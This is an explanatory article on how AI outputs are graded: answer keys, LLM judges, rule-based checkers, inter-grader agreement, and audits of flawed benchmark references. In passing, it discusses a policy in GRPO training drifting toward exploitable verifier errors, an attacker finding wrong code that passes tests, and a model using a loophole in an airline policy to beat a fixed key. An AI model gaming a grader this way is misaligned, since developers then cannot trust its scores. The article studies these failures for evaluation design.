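# Fixed Answer Keys and Grader Judgment in Scoring AI Outputs

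## What does it mean to bind a grader to a source?

People score the outputs of AI systems to find out how good a model is and to train it. The grader is whatever assigns the score, which can be a person, a short program or another language model. Often the grader compares the output with a reference that a test designer fixed before grading began, such as an answer key or a set of software tests. A bound grader has to follow its reference, while a grader with discretion may use its own judgment where the reference is unclear, wrong or doesn't cover the case. Most real grading setups fall between the two.

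The question "How many moons does Saturn have?" hardly seems to need judgment. Suppose a test writer added it to a benchmark (a standard set of questions) in March 2025 and took the answer from that month's news. Astronomers had just confirmed 128 new moons, bringing the total to 274, according to UBC's press release *Saturn still reigns supreme as moon king with 128 new moons* (2025). The answer key therefore reads "274". In August 2026, a model replies only "Saturn has 285 confirmed moons, up from 274".

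### Six ways to grade one answer

Here are six ways to grade that reply, roughly in order of how much they leave to the grader.

1. Exact match. A program compares the whole reply with the key. The two strings differ, so the reply fails. It would also fail against a key of "285", because of the extra words.

2. A looser program or test. Inspect, the evaluation toolkit of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), comes with several, which UK AISI's *Standard Scorers* describes. One looks for the key anywhere in the output. It passes the reply, since "274" does occur there, although the model offered it as the old number. Another looks for the key at the end of the output, and it passes the reply for the same bad reason. A program that extracts the first number finds 285 and fails it. Allow a tolerance of 5 percent and the reply passes again, because 285 is only 4 percent above 274.

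3. An LLM judge with a key. Here a language model reads both the key and the reply. In one version that UK AISI supplies, the judge has to say whether the output contains the fact in the key, and it would probably fail this reply. A sample prompt from the developer OpenAI is looser: 1 for an exact match, 0.5 if the two are "somewhat similar in meaning", otherwise 0, with a pass mark of 0.5. Is 285 somewhat similar in meaning to 274? The judge has to settle that by itself.

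4. A named source. The test designer writes down no number and instead names an outside publication or dataset for the grader to consult. The International Astronomical Union had raised the count to 285 in March 2026, while NASA's Saturn catalogue still had 274 in August, according to Space Daily's *Saturn now has at least 285 confirmed moons* (2026). Meanwhile a NASA page for children, NASA's *How Many Moons Does Each Planet Have?*, already had 293 as of June. The reply passes if the designer named the astronomers' union and fails if the designer named either NASA page.

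5. A rubric, meaning a written list of criteria, often weighted. One might give two points for a count that an astronomical body has published, one for noting that the count changes and one for dating it. The reply earns three out of four. (A rubric can also bring errors of its own, if its author chose the wrong criteria.)

6. Overall impression. The grader sees the question and the reply and has to say whether the reply is good. Inspect allows this too: an example in UK AISI's *model graded* has no key at all, only a criterion in the judge's prompt. A judge whose training data ended before March 2025 may fail the reply because the count was then 146. A judge with web access may find 293 and also fail it. A third may pass it because it sounds precise.

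The reply was out of date, since the most recent count available that August was 293. *Saturn's moons and rings*, from the German space agency DLR, gave the same figure in October. Exact match reached a defensible verdict, but only by luck, because the same key would have failed a reply of "293" and passed a reply of "274". A correct verdict on one answer is therefore weak evidence that the grading arrangement is sound.

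### Who fixes, who matches, who overrules

For each of these verdicts, someone determines the correct answer, someone judges whether the output matches it, and someone may have the authority to set the result aside.

These three decisions are easy to confuse, especially when a developer reports only that "an LLM graded the answers". That could mean that a human expert fixed every answer and the model only checked the wording, or that the model supplied the correct answers from its own training. With exact match, the test writer sets the correct answer, a program compares the response with it, and nobody can overrule the key. When a judge scores by overall impression, that judge makes all three decisions. Whether an LLM judge can overrule a key it finds mistaken depends on its prompt.

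*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a practical guide to testing from the AI company Anthropic, describes a failure of each kind. In the first, the evaluation nonprofit METR found that some of its tasks told models to reach a stated score, while the grading required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instructions lost points. More careful matching would not have helped, because the designers had set the wrong target.

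The second is a matching failure, where the reference is correct but the grader compares answers to it too strictly. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published computational results, the grader penalized "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". Anthropic's Opus 4.5 first scored 42 percent and later 95 percent. Better matching accounted for only part of that increase, because the team also dealt with ambiguous tasks and tasks that nobody could reproduce exactly, and gave the model a less restrictive set of tools.

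In the third case, a simulated airline booking, Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and used it to get the customer a better result than the test designers had planned for. The grader correctly found that this solution didn't match the designers' fixed answer, so the model failed the test as written. That leaves open whether anyone should be able to record an override, a documented decision to depart from the reference in this one case. Anthropic's view is that the model found the better solution for the user. An airline might disagree, which is a reason to decide in advance who can override the reference.

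Designers can also make a matching decision before any output arrives. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* counts an output in the wrong format as incorrect and keeps it in the total. That seems fair if the question asked for the format, but otherwise the score partly measures whether the model guessed which format the designer expected.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers have long argued over a similar choice, between rules and standards. A rule, such as a 55-mile-an-hour speed limit, has its content fixed before anyone acts. If the law instead requires "a reasonable speed," it sets a standard, and courts decide afterwards, case by case, what counts as reasonable. An answer key works like a rule, and "accept any good answer" works like a standard.

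*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), the best-known economic treatment, centers on cost. Rules typically cost more to write, because someone has to work out the right content in advance. Standards cost more to use, because each person must predict what the standard will require, and each judge must work it out again for each case. Which is cheaper therefore depends on how often the question comes up. Suppose, with made-up prices, that an expert charges $30 to research one entry for an answer key, which a program then applies for almost nothing, while a grader who works out the answer afresh costs $2 each time. The key is cheaper from the sixteenth answer on. Benchmarks put the same questions to many models, and training can put them to one model thousands of times, so keys tend to be cheaper for both. Judgment is cheaper for a question that will be asked only once, and tends to be cheaper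 when the answer keeps changing, since the designer must pay the $30 again after each change.

Kaplow distinguishes when a law's content is decided from how detailed the law is, and graders need the same distinction. A rubric with forty criteria is complicated, but its author decided most of its content beforehand, while the simple instruction "Pass the answer if it is reasonable" leaves almost everything to the grader. Adding detail doesn't necessarily reduce discretion, because an item such as "explains the main risk clearly" is itself a standard, and the grader must still decide which risk is the main one and what counts as clear.

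The comparison with law fails in one respect. For Kaplow, one advantage of rules is that people can easily learn what they require and act on it. A legislator wants drivers to do this, but a test designer doesn't want a model to learn the answer key, because a model that has seen "274" can repeat it without knowing anything about Saturn. The designer wants the model to know what kind of answer to give but to have to find the answer itself.

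### Two errors, two uses of a score

A grader makes a false acceptance when it gives credit to an output that doesn't deserve it, as when the substring check passed the Saturn reply for mentioning the old number. It makes a false rejection when it denies credit to an output that does deserve it. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives the example of an exact-match program, which treats "The capital is Madison" and "Madison" as different strings, though both may answer the question correctly.

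The false acceptance rate is the share of undeserving outputs that the grader passes, and the false rejection rate is the share of deserving outputs that it fails. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, their survey of 58 studies of grading errors, that the designer must choose what counts as deserving. A correct answer reached through faulty reasoning deserves credit if the designer cares only about the final answer, but giving it credit is a false acceptance if the designer cares about valid reasoning.

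How much such errors matter depends on what the score is for. When the score is used to measure a model's accuracy, the errors can cancel out. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. If the grader rejects 4 percent of the right answers and accepts 6 percent of the wrong ones, it makes 24 mistakes of each kind, and the reported score is still 60 percent, the true figure.

Errors rarely cancel that neatly, but a grader can still rank models correctly when they don't. With the same two error rates, a second model that truly gets 70 percent right would score 69. The order is still correct, though the gap has shrunk from ten points to nine. This assumes that the grader errs equally often on both models. If one model writes in a format that the grader handles badly, the errors will bias the comparison, and a larger test won't remove that bias.

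Now use the same grader for training. Developers have often done so: OpenAI offered one set of graders for both evaluation and fine-tuning, though it is now retiring them. In training the score becomes a reward label, and the grader usually goes by the name of verifier. The model in training, known as the policy, writes several responses to a question. The verifier gives each a 1 or a 0, and the training algorithm makes the better-scoring responses more likely in future. In GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used algorithm, the size of the push on each response is called its advantage:

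advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy writes eight responses to a hard question, all of them wrong, and the verifier accepts one. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the accepted response gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each of the others about −0.4. In a test of 1,000 questions, one false acceptance would change the score by a tenth of a percentage point. Here it determines the whole update from the question and trains the policy toward a wrong response.

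If the verifier accepts a wrong answer at random, later questions will mostly push the policy in other directions. But if the false acceptance has a cause that the policy can reproduce, it is an exploitable error, and each round of training makes it more common. For instance, a substring check passes any reply that lists enough numbers, so a policy could drift toward listing numbers. Gupta and Joshi write that GRPO "amplifies whatever the verifier accepts". Measurement doesn't reinforce errors this way, because the model being tested doesn't change in response to its score.

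### Agreement between graders

Counting false acceptances and false rejections requires knowing which outputs deserved credit. Often nobody knows for certain, so the practical substitute is to have two graders score the same outputs and see how often they agree. Anthropic's definition of a good task requires that two experts in the field, working separately, reach the same verdict.

Raw agreement flatters graders, though. Two graders who each pass nearly everything will agree nearly all the time, even if neither reads a word. Cohen's kappa, which takes its name from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. It compares the agreement that the graders reached with the agreement to expect if each kept the same pass rate but handed out passes independently of the other. Suppose two graders score 100 answers:

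| | Second grader passes | Second grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grader passes | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| First grader fails | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

They agree on 60 passes and 25 fails, so observed agreement is 0.85. The first grader passes 70 percent and the second passes 65 percent. By chance alone both would pass an answer with probability 0.70 × 0.65 = 0.455, and both would fail it with probability 0.30 × 0.35 = 0.105. Expected agreement is the sum, 0.56. Kappa is the share of the remaining room that the graders actually covered:

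kappa = (0.85 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.29 / 0.44 ≈ 0.66

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The value also depends on how many answers pass. On an easier test, both graders might pass 82 answers, only the first pass 8, only the second pass 7, and both fail 3. They still agree on 85 out of 100, but expected agreement rises to about 0.81 and kappa drops to about 0.20. The graders may be no more careless than before, since the test had very few failing answers on which they could show that they recognize one. Kappa is therefore hard to interpret without the pass rates.

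Kappa also treats the two graders as equals, so it can't show which of them is wrong. In the first table, if the second grader is always right, the first has a false acceptance rate of 29 percent (10 of 35) and a false rejection rate of 8 percent (5 of 65). If the first grader is always right, the second has rates of 17 and 14 percent. Kappa is 0.66 in both cases. Two graders who both followed the March 2025 key to Saturn's moons would have a perfect kappa of 1, but in August 2026 both would have passed "274" and failed "293".

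## How often is the reference itself wrong or incomplete?

Agreement between graders can't reveal a bad key, so someone has to check the references directly. Several teams did so in 2026 and found that some faults raise scores and others lower them.

An answer key can be wrong. *Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on a family of Arabic-language models, gives two examples. One Arabic general-knowledge benchmark gives the number of NATO members as 15, a Cold War figure (there are now 32). An Arabic version of a grade-school math benchmark includes a worked solution that miscounts the coins in the question. A grader who follows a wrong key marks down models that answer correctly and gives credit to models that make the same mistake as the key.

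A key can also be right but leave out other valid answers. The same report describes a question about Arab culture with three equally plausible options, only one of which earns credit. A grader who follows this key will make false rejections but no false acceptances.

Some checks cover only part of what the task asked for. In one simulated office task, an agent has to tell each manager how much some equipment costs and whether the budget is large enough. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) gave the official grader replies with the correct totals but the wrong judgment about the budget. The replies got full credit because the grader checks only the totals. Since this fault causes wrong answers to be accepted, people who review only a model's failures won't find it.

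The Jais developers had three LLM judges examine the items in 15 Arabic benchmark sets and removed the 5.3 percent that all three found flawed. This may well be an undercount, since one dissenting judge was enough to keep an item, but it describes whole benchmarks, unlike most of the larger figures in circulation.

### Two audits of coding tests

The best-known large figure is for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. Each problem is based on a real issue report. The model changes the code without seeing the tests, and it passes if the tests for the original human fix succeed and nothing that used to work has broken. OpenAI released this version in 2024 after engineers reviewed 1,699 candidate problems, with three engineers per problem, to screen out unfair tests.

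They missed a good many. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4 percent of the 138 had serious flaws in the tests or the problem description:

- In 35.5 percent, the tests insisted on details of one particular solution. One problem asks for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem never mentions, so a working solution that calls its function something else crashes the tests.
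- In 18.8 percent, the tests checked for things that nobody had asked for. One human fix dealt with three bugs in a math function, and the tests cover all three, but the problem describes only one.
- The remaining 5.1 percent had assorted other faults.

The 59 percent figure covers only the 138 problems the engineers reviewed, which make up 27.6 percent of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI chose those problems because o3, a strong model, kept failing them. Unfair tests are one cause of repeated failure, so they will be overrepresented in this sample. The engineers found about 82 flawed problems, which is 16 percent of the full 500. The true share for the whole benchmark is at least that, but probably well below 59 percent, since o3 could reliably pass the tests for the other 362.

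Image recognition shows how strong this selection effect can be. People have relabeled all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard benchmark, so researchers can count the wrong labels in any subset. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, found that 11.1 percent of the original labels were wrong overall. Among the images that one ordinary classifier got wrong, about a quarter of the set, 28 percent were mislabeled. Among those that all 66 classifiers got wrong, 61 percent were mislabeled. OpenAI's selection also kept about a quarter of the problems. If flaws were as concentrated in that quarter as in Guo's, roughly 24 percent of all SWE-bench Verified problems would be flawed. This is only a rough guess, because it applies a result about photographs to bug fixes.

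A model's disagreement with a key doesn't show that the key is wrong. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited cybersecurity benchmarks in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*. They used an automated checker with web search to review 998 questions on which most models contradicted the key. The checker found the key wrong in 238 cases and the models wrong in 653.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that too. An automated filter checked all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents investigated these, a researcher made the final decisions, and 200 were judged broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken. Those counts are 27.4 and 34.1 percent of the public set, so OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. Unlike the 59.4 percent,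 this estimate covers the whole public benchmark, but it assumes that every unflagged task is sound, and neither group of reviewers looked at those. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation.

"Broken" doesn't mean "impossible". The best models had reached 80.3 percent on SWE-bench Pro. If only 70 percent of the tasks are sound, those models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these passes are presumably false acceptances: the engineers found that for 9.4 percent of the benchmark, the most common complaint was a test too thin to catch an incomplete fix. SWE-bench Verified has the same weakness, which an audit of failures could hardly reveal. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which an automated attacker, searching for code that was wrong but would pass, succeeded on 28.5 percent of the Verified tasks it tried. (An ordinary model isn't searching for such code, so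 it should stumble on it less often.)

In other cases, a model may pass an unfair test because it has seen the solution before. GPT-5.2 solved 31 Verified problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem statement didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning shows it recalling the parameter from the software's release notes.

### What maintainers would merge

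Even a fair and thorough test doesn't measure everything that matters to maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a software project. In a March 2026 study, four active maintainers from three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written code changes (pull requests) and said whether they would accept each one. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. The newest models in the study were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the acceptance rates are out of date, but the comparison between two ways of grading the same code is still useful.

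Maintainers aren't always consistent, so the researchers also mixed in 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers approved only 68 percent of them.

The researchers used that figure to correct the rates for AI. Suppose that a share g of a model's changes is good enough to merge, that maintainers approve a good change 68 percent of the time, and that they never approve a bad one. Then:

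observed acceptance = 0.68 × g, so g = observed acceptance / 0.68

A model's observed rate of 34 percent becomes 50 percent after correction. On average, acceptance was about 35 percentage points below the test score before this correction and about 24 points below after it.

The correction assumes that all the human fixes are good and that maintainers err only by rejecting good changes. If they also accept 10 percent of bad changes, an observed acceptance rate of 34 percent means that 0.34 = 0.68g + 0.10(1 − g), where g is the share of the models' changes that are good. Then g is 41 percent instead of 50, and the correction would overstate the models' results. But maintainers may have recognized some of the human fixes, which are public. In that case, the 68 percent baseline is too high and the correction is too small.

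The study also assumed that a maintainer would refuse every change that failed the tests, which is in tension with OpenAI's audit. As a check, maintainers reviewed 31 failing changes across 27 problems and found an acceptable one for only one problem. The two results can both be true, because a test that would reject some correct solutions may still be right to reject a particular change, and OpenAI looked where failures cluster. But the check is weak support for the assumption, since it covered only 31 changes and they weren't chosen at random.

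Some of the 24-point gap should count against the tests, since maintainers turned down changes that didn't fix the reported problem or that broke other code. They also turned down code for being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions, which a test of whether a bug is gone doesn't measure. The models also had one attempt each, while a human contributor would get comments and try again. So the gap is evidence against treating code that passes the tests as ready to merge, but it doesn't show that models couldn't write mergeable code.

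### Written policies and simulated customers

Some benchmarks test whether an AI agent will follow a company's rules by giving it a written policy and a customer to deal with. One of these, τ²-bench, is the source of the flight-booking case, in which Claude Opus 4.5 failed a test by finding a loophole. The customer held a Basic Economy ticket, and the policy forbids changes to Basic Economy flights. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the expected response was to refuse. But the policy also lets any customer change cabin, so the model upgraded the ticket, then moved the flight under the rules for the new fare.

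This served the customer better than a refusal, which would have meant no new flight. The policy doesn't settle whether it was also correct. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) points out that the policy permits each step but doesn't cover taking one in order to take the other. A careful human agent could defend either course, but the answer key accepts only one.

Cao found gaps of this sort behind 7 of the 50 airline tasks. GPT-5 succeeded in 32 percent of its attempts at those seven tasks and 65 percent of its attempts at the others, while two weaker models did only about five points worse on the seven. Dropping the seven tasks raises GPT-5's overall success rate from 60.0 to 64.5 percent and the other two models' rates by less than a point. Each model attempted each task only four times, so luck could account for some of the difference. But if the seven tasks were merely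 hard, one would expect the strongest model's success rate to fall the least on them.

The benchmark's maintainers have since revised 29 of the 50 tasks, including all seven. Two of the seven depend on whether the upgrade trick is allowed, and the revised answer keys allow it in one and forbid it in the other. The answers differ because the simulated customer has new instructions, but the policy is as unclear as before. Cao would add a clarifying sentence to the policy. That seems to be the better fix because it would also settle the question for future tasks.

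Other keys contradict a clear policy. On one line of a tax form in the RuleArena benchmark, the filer must subtract one number from another and enter zero if the result is negative. The program that computed the answer key left out the zero rule. In one case it carried −$1,090 forward, so the key showed a $387 refund for a taxpayer who owed $703. Xiao and Cai restored the rule, which changed 27 of the 300 keys, and rescored three models' existing answers. The models gained 15, 20 and 25 correct answers. One answer changed from correct to incorrect, because it had matched the bad key only when the model's own mistakes happened to produce the same total.

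Xiao and Cai audited nine policy benchmarks. One asks whether an agent's actions broke a policy, and its test set contains 60 groups of identical questions with conflicting labels. These conflicts let them show that the labels were unreliable without deciding which ones were correct. A model that always gives the same answer to the same question must disagree with at least 61 of the 11,545 labels, which has a tiny effect on its score. They don't give an overall error rate for any benchmark because they searched for faults where they expected to find them.

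In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed the full records of 496 tasks from benchmarks that test whether agents can use software tools. They disagreed with the official verdict on 92 tasks, or 18.5 percent. The disagreement rate ranged from 9.8 percent on part of τ²-bench to 30.5 percent on a benchmark with an LLM judge. Some of these disagreements involved sound references that a grader applied too rigidly or misread.

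The reference is plainly at fault in two of their examples. In one, a customer canceled two flight reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights would cost. The agent correctly answered $708 but failed because the grader searched the reply for "1628", a total that includes the canceled flights. In the other, a customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a human without processing either return. The agent got credit because the grader required the database to be unchanged and never checked for the returns.

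### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Even when a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof, the statement being proved may not match the original problem. In Lean, a programming language for formal mathematics, someone translates a problem into a formal statement, a model writes a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks it. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. But the kernel doesn't receive the original English problem, so it can't check whether the translation is faithful.

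Translations go wrong easily. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and dividing by zero gives zero. A translator who forgets this can change a problem's meaning without getting an error message. An early version of one benchmark problem had contradictory assumptions. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the "theorem" had a trivial proof that used none of the intended mathematics.

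Sometimes the English statement is already wrong. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a problem about the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy that gives the general solution as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. For n = 1, this gives x = 2, u = 1 and y = 5, so the two sides of the equation are 28 and 40. The formula has x and u swapped. With u + x√3 on the left, n = 1 gives x = 1 and y = 4, and both sides are 16. Of 227 statements that *Beyond Compilation* (2026) takes from four university textbooks, 18 were false as written or had lost necessary context during extraction.

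Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, 398 of them with a machine-checkable certificate that something was wrong. Neither number can be converted into an error rate, because the versions overlap and many warnings are false alarms.

A faulty reference can lower or raise scores. The team took 20 statements that were impossible to prove as written and corrected them by hand. Two AI provers had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two, so the faulty statements had lowered their scores. A translation that drops part of the problem raises scores instead, because what remains is easier. For example, the AI system Aristotle proved the formal version of Problem 124 on a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. People noticed only afterward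 that this version was weaker than what Erdős had meant to ask. The proof was correct, but a person still had to compare the statement with the question.

### How a few wrong keys can reverse a ranking

Bad references, like a grader's other errors, threaten a ranking mainly when they affect the models unequally.

Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions and 5 percent of its answer keys are wrong. Model A answers 97 percent of the questions correctly, with the same accuracy whether the key is right or wrong. Model B answers 98 percent of the correctly keyed questions correctly and matches the wrong key on all the others.

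| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Credit on 9,500 sound questions | 9,215 | 9,310 |
| Credit on 500 badly keyed questions | 0 | 500 |
| Reported score | 92.15% | 98.1% |
| Correct answers on badly keyed questions | 485 | 0 |
| True accuracy | 97% | 93.1% |

Model A is better by 3.9 points but appears worse by almost 6. A 5 percent error rate in the key has moved the gap by nearly 10 points, because A can lose a point and B can gain one on the same badly keyed question. The calculation assumes that when A gets a badly keyed question wrong, its answer never matches the key. This assumption hardly matters here, because there are only 15 such questions, and matching the key on all of them would raise A's score to only 92.3 percent.

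Model B is an extreme case, but a model could come to resemble it by seeing the answer key in training or by learning the error from the same source as the benchmark's designers. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), a study of seven benchmarks, traces some wrong labels to errors in older datasets that designers had copied.

Audits that checked actual rankings found that they moved much less. Guo rescored models on part of ImageNet-Hard, where 32 percent of the images had no correct label among the accepted answers, and none of the top ten moved by more than two places. A medical audit in *From Small to Large* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to check 612 answer keys, most of them for questions that models had missed or disagreed on, and upheld 125 complaints. Removing those questions raised all twelve models' scores by two to three points and changed their order only by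 separating two models that had been tied. The similar gains are what one would expect if none of the models had learned the bad keys.

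## Do graders apply a sound reference correctly?

A grader with a correct key still has to compare it with whatever the model wrote. The key might be "1/2" while the model writes "0.5", "one half", or a paragraph ending in "so the chance is 50%". Programs and language models both get some of these comparisons wrong, programs mostly by rejecting correct answers and language models more often by accepting wrong ones.

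### How a program compares two answers

A rule-based checker for math answers usually works in three steps. Suppose the key is `\frac{1}{2}`, which is one half in the typesetting language LaTeX, and a response ends with `\boxed{\dfrac{1}{2}}`.

1. Extract the answer. The program looks for the final answer, often inside a box marker that the prompt told the model to use. Here it finds `\dfrac{1}{2}`. If the model forgot the box, the program may pick up the wrong piece of text or nothing at all.
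2. Normalize it. The program removes differences that don't affect the meaning, such as extra spaces. It also turns `\dfrac`, which only prints a larger fraction, into `\frac`.
3. Test for equivalence. The program compares the two strings. If they differ, some checkers convert both to numbers and see whether they are close enough, and then try an algebra package.

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four such checkers on 4,990 reference answers. Xin rewrote each answer in ways that can't change its meaning, then had the checkers compare the rewrites with the original. Any rejection is therefore an error, and no one has to review it to establish that.

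| Checker | Rewrites accepted | Without made-up answers |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | 57.5% |
| Math-Verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9% | 84.1% |
| Three-stage checker (string, number, algebra) | 87.3% | 88.3% |
| String normalizer from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 87.8% |

The top two rows are the same software with different settings. The normalizer's 95.2 percent, in the bottom row, is somewhat inflated. Xin wrote 2,000 of the reference answers to cover rare formats, and without them the normalizer drops to second place. Xin also scored each checker only on the formats it is meant to handle. The normalizer rejected every rewrite that involved a set or an unreduced fraction, and counting those would lower its score to about 87 percent.

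Most of the errors have trivial causes. In Math-Verify's default setting, spaces and punctuation caused 93 percent of the failures. For example, it accepts `\frac{1}{2}` but rejects the same fraction followed by a period. The three-stage checker never rejected a correct rewrite, but it crashed on 12.7 percent of them. A developer who logs crashes can find and fix those cases, but a crash recorded as a zero looks like the model's mistake.

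The three-stage checker also accepted some wrong answers. It lets a number differ from the key by up to 0.01 percent of the key, which is exactly 1 when the key is 10,000, so it accepts 10,001. Xin found that the checker accepted every answer that was off by one when the key was 10,000 or more, and none when the key was smaller. This tolerance makes sense for measurements but not for counting problems.

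Models don't produce these rewrites at equal rates, so these results don't show that a checker loses up to half of all correct answers. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) looked at real responses instead. They had a small reasoning model answer each of roughly 250,000 math problems four times, and collected 226,000 responses that a popular checker had rejected. Two language models then regraded these using the answer key, and both judged 87,000 of them (38.5 percent) correct. The researchers checked 200 of the 87,000 by hand and agreed on 199.

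The 38.5 percent is a share of the rejections, although the paper's abstract presents it as a share of all responses. The false rejection rate is much lower. There were about a million responses, so the checker accepted at most 774,000. If it accepted that many and all of them were correct, then:

false rejection rate = 87,000 / (87,000 + 774,000) ≈ 10%

The real rate is probably a little higher, because some responses had no boxed answer and so belong in neither group. Still, 10 percent is within the range Gupta and Joshi report for math, where rule-based checkers miss 7 to 14 percent of correct answers and at least 99 percent of the answers they accept are correct. On general science questions, the checkers miss 42 to 65 percent of correct answers.

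Ordinary language may explain much of that difference, since science answers presumably contain more of it. Xu and colleagues found that ordinary language in the key or the response was the most common cause of false rejections, ahead of formatting and notation.

### Two causes of one jump on CORE-Bench

*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* separates two causes of Claude Opus 4.5's rise from 42 to 95 percent on the benchmark. Changing the agent setup, the software through which the model runs commands and sees the results, raised the score by 36 points to 78 percent under the old grading. Repairing the grading then added the other 17 points.

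The split could have been different if the team had repaired the grading first, but they don't give a score for the old setup with the new grading. I expect the grading repairs would raise the score less with the old setup, because an agent that can't get a paper's code to run gains nothing from a fairer comparison of results.

The team regraded eight tasks by hand and passed Opus 4.5 on all of them. On some, the model had interpreted the task in a reasonable way that the grader didn't account for. The team removed a ninth task because it needed a dataset that is no longer online.

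The matching errors came from a rule that looks careful. The team had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a 95 percent prediction interval, the range where one more run should usually land. With three runs, the standard formula is:

mean ± 4.30 × s × √(1 + 1/3) ≈ mean ± 5s

Here s is the standard deviation of the three results. If they are 96.1, 96.2 and 96.3, then s is 0.1 and any answer from about 95.7 to 96.7 passes. But some code gives exactly the same result every time, so s is zero, the interval has no width, and a model that rounds 96.124991 to 96.12 fails.

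When the team built CORE-Bench, the best agents scored around 20 percent, so few got far enough to run into these faults. The team now recommends checking the last unsolved tasks on any benchmark by hand.

The setup also changed which model scored higher, independently of the grading. Under the old setup, the earlier Opus 4.1 scored 51 percent and beat Opus 4.5. Under the new one, Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points lower, while Opus 4.5 scored far higher. The 95 percent is also hard to compare with other models' scores, since the team describes regrading only Opus 4.5's responses by hand.

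### Language models as matchers

A language model can tell that "one half" and "50%" are the same answer, so it should avoid many of a program's false rejections. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of grader on 2,000 responses that people had already labeled, half of them correct. The program Math-Verify judged 67 percent of them correctly, and the best LLM judge 96 percent. Math-Verify scored 86 percent on numerical answers but only 55 percent on multiple choice and 52 percent on text, where guessing would get 50.

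Yan and colleagues also built a harder set of 1,000 responses on which five language models had split three to two. On this set, Math-Verify scored 76 percent and GPT-4o scored 73. I wouldn't give that lead much weight. Only 29 percent of the responses were correct, so a program that rejected everything would have scored 71. The set also consists of cases that confuse language models, which puts LLM judges at a disadvantage. The best LLM judge still scored 88 percent.

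Some LLM judges are much worse than these. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on 500 math problems in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. An LLM judge rejected 16.2 percent of the correct answers and accepted 33.6 percent of the wrong ones.

Long answers are where programs need the most help. Xin put the words "The answer is" in front of correct answers, and three of the checkers accepted only 28 to 49 percent of them. (Xin doesn't count these as errors, because the checkers aren't all designed to extract an answer from a sentence.)

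For LLM judges, the usual prompt comes from OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reprints it in full. An answer is correct if it contains everything important in the key and nothing that contradicts it. One example asks for the names of Barack Obama's children. A reply that names both but adds that the writer would have to double-check is correct, while a reply that offers three possible pairs of names, including the right pair, is incorrect. "I don't know" gets a third label, "not attempted". This rule is better than searching for the key anywhere in the reply, because a model can't pass by listing guesses.

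The prompt isn't entirely consistent, though. Under one of its rules, a number must be correct to the last significant figure of the key, so with a key of "120k", the judge should pass 115k and fail 113k. But another example, meant to show that a model may leave out the unit, passes "1.75" against a key of "1.73 m", even though 1.75 should fail under the rule about significant figures.

Even clear instructions may not be enough. Lee and colleagues cite earlier studies in which LLM judges favored longer answers and marked down answers that expressed uncertainty.

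### When the judge disagrees with the key

A judge that believes it already knows the answer may ignore the key. To test this, Lee and colleagues replaced the original keys with wrong ones. One question asks who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 World Cup, and the key is Gianluigi Buffon. They replaced Buffon with either a plausible wrong answer (Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper) or a random name from the same dataset (Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer). They also wrote one answer to match each key, so an original key and its replacement give four pairings of key and answer. The judge should pass an answer only if it matches the key it was given.

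Thirteen models judged questions from four datasets. The accuracy gap is a judge's accuracy with the original keys minus its accuracy with the swapped ones. On SciQ, a set of science questions, random swaps cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.5 to 49.8 percent, a gap of almost 49 points. GPT-5 only fell from 97.6 to 95.3. This is how often each gave the right verdict in each pairing:

| Key | Answer | Right verdict | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
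|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Pass | 96.3% | 99.8% |
| Original | Swapped | Fail | 97.6% | 95.2% |
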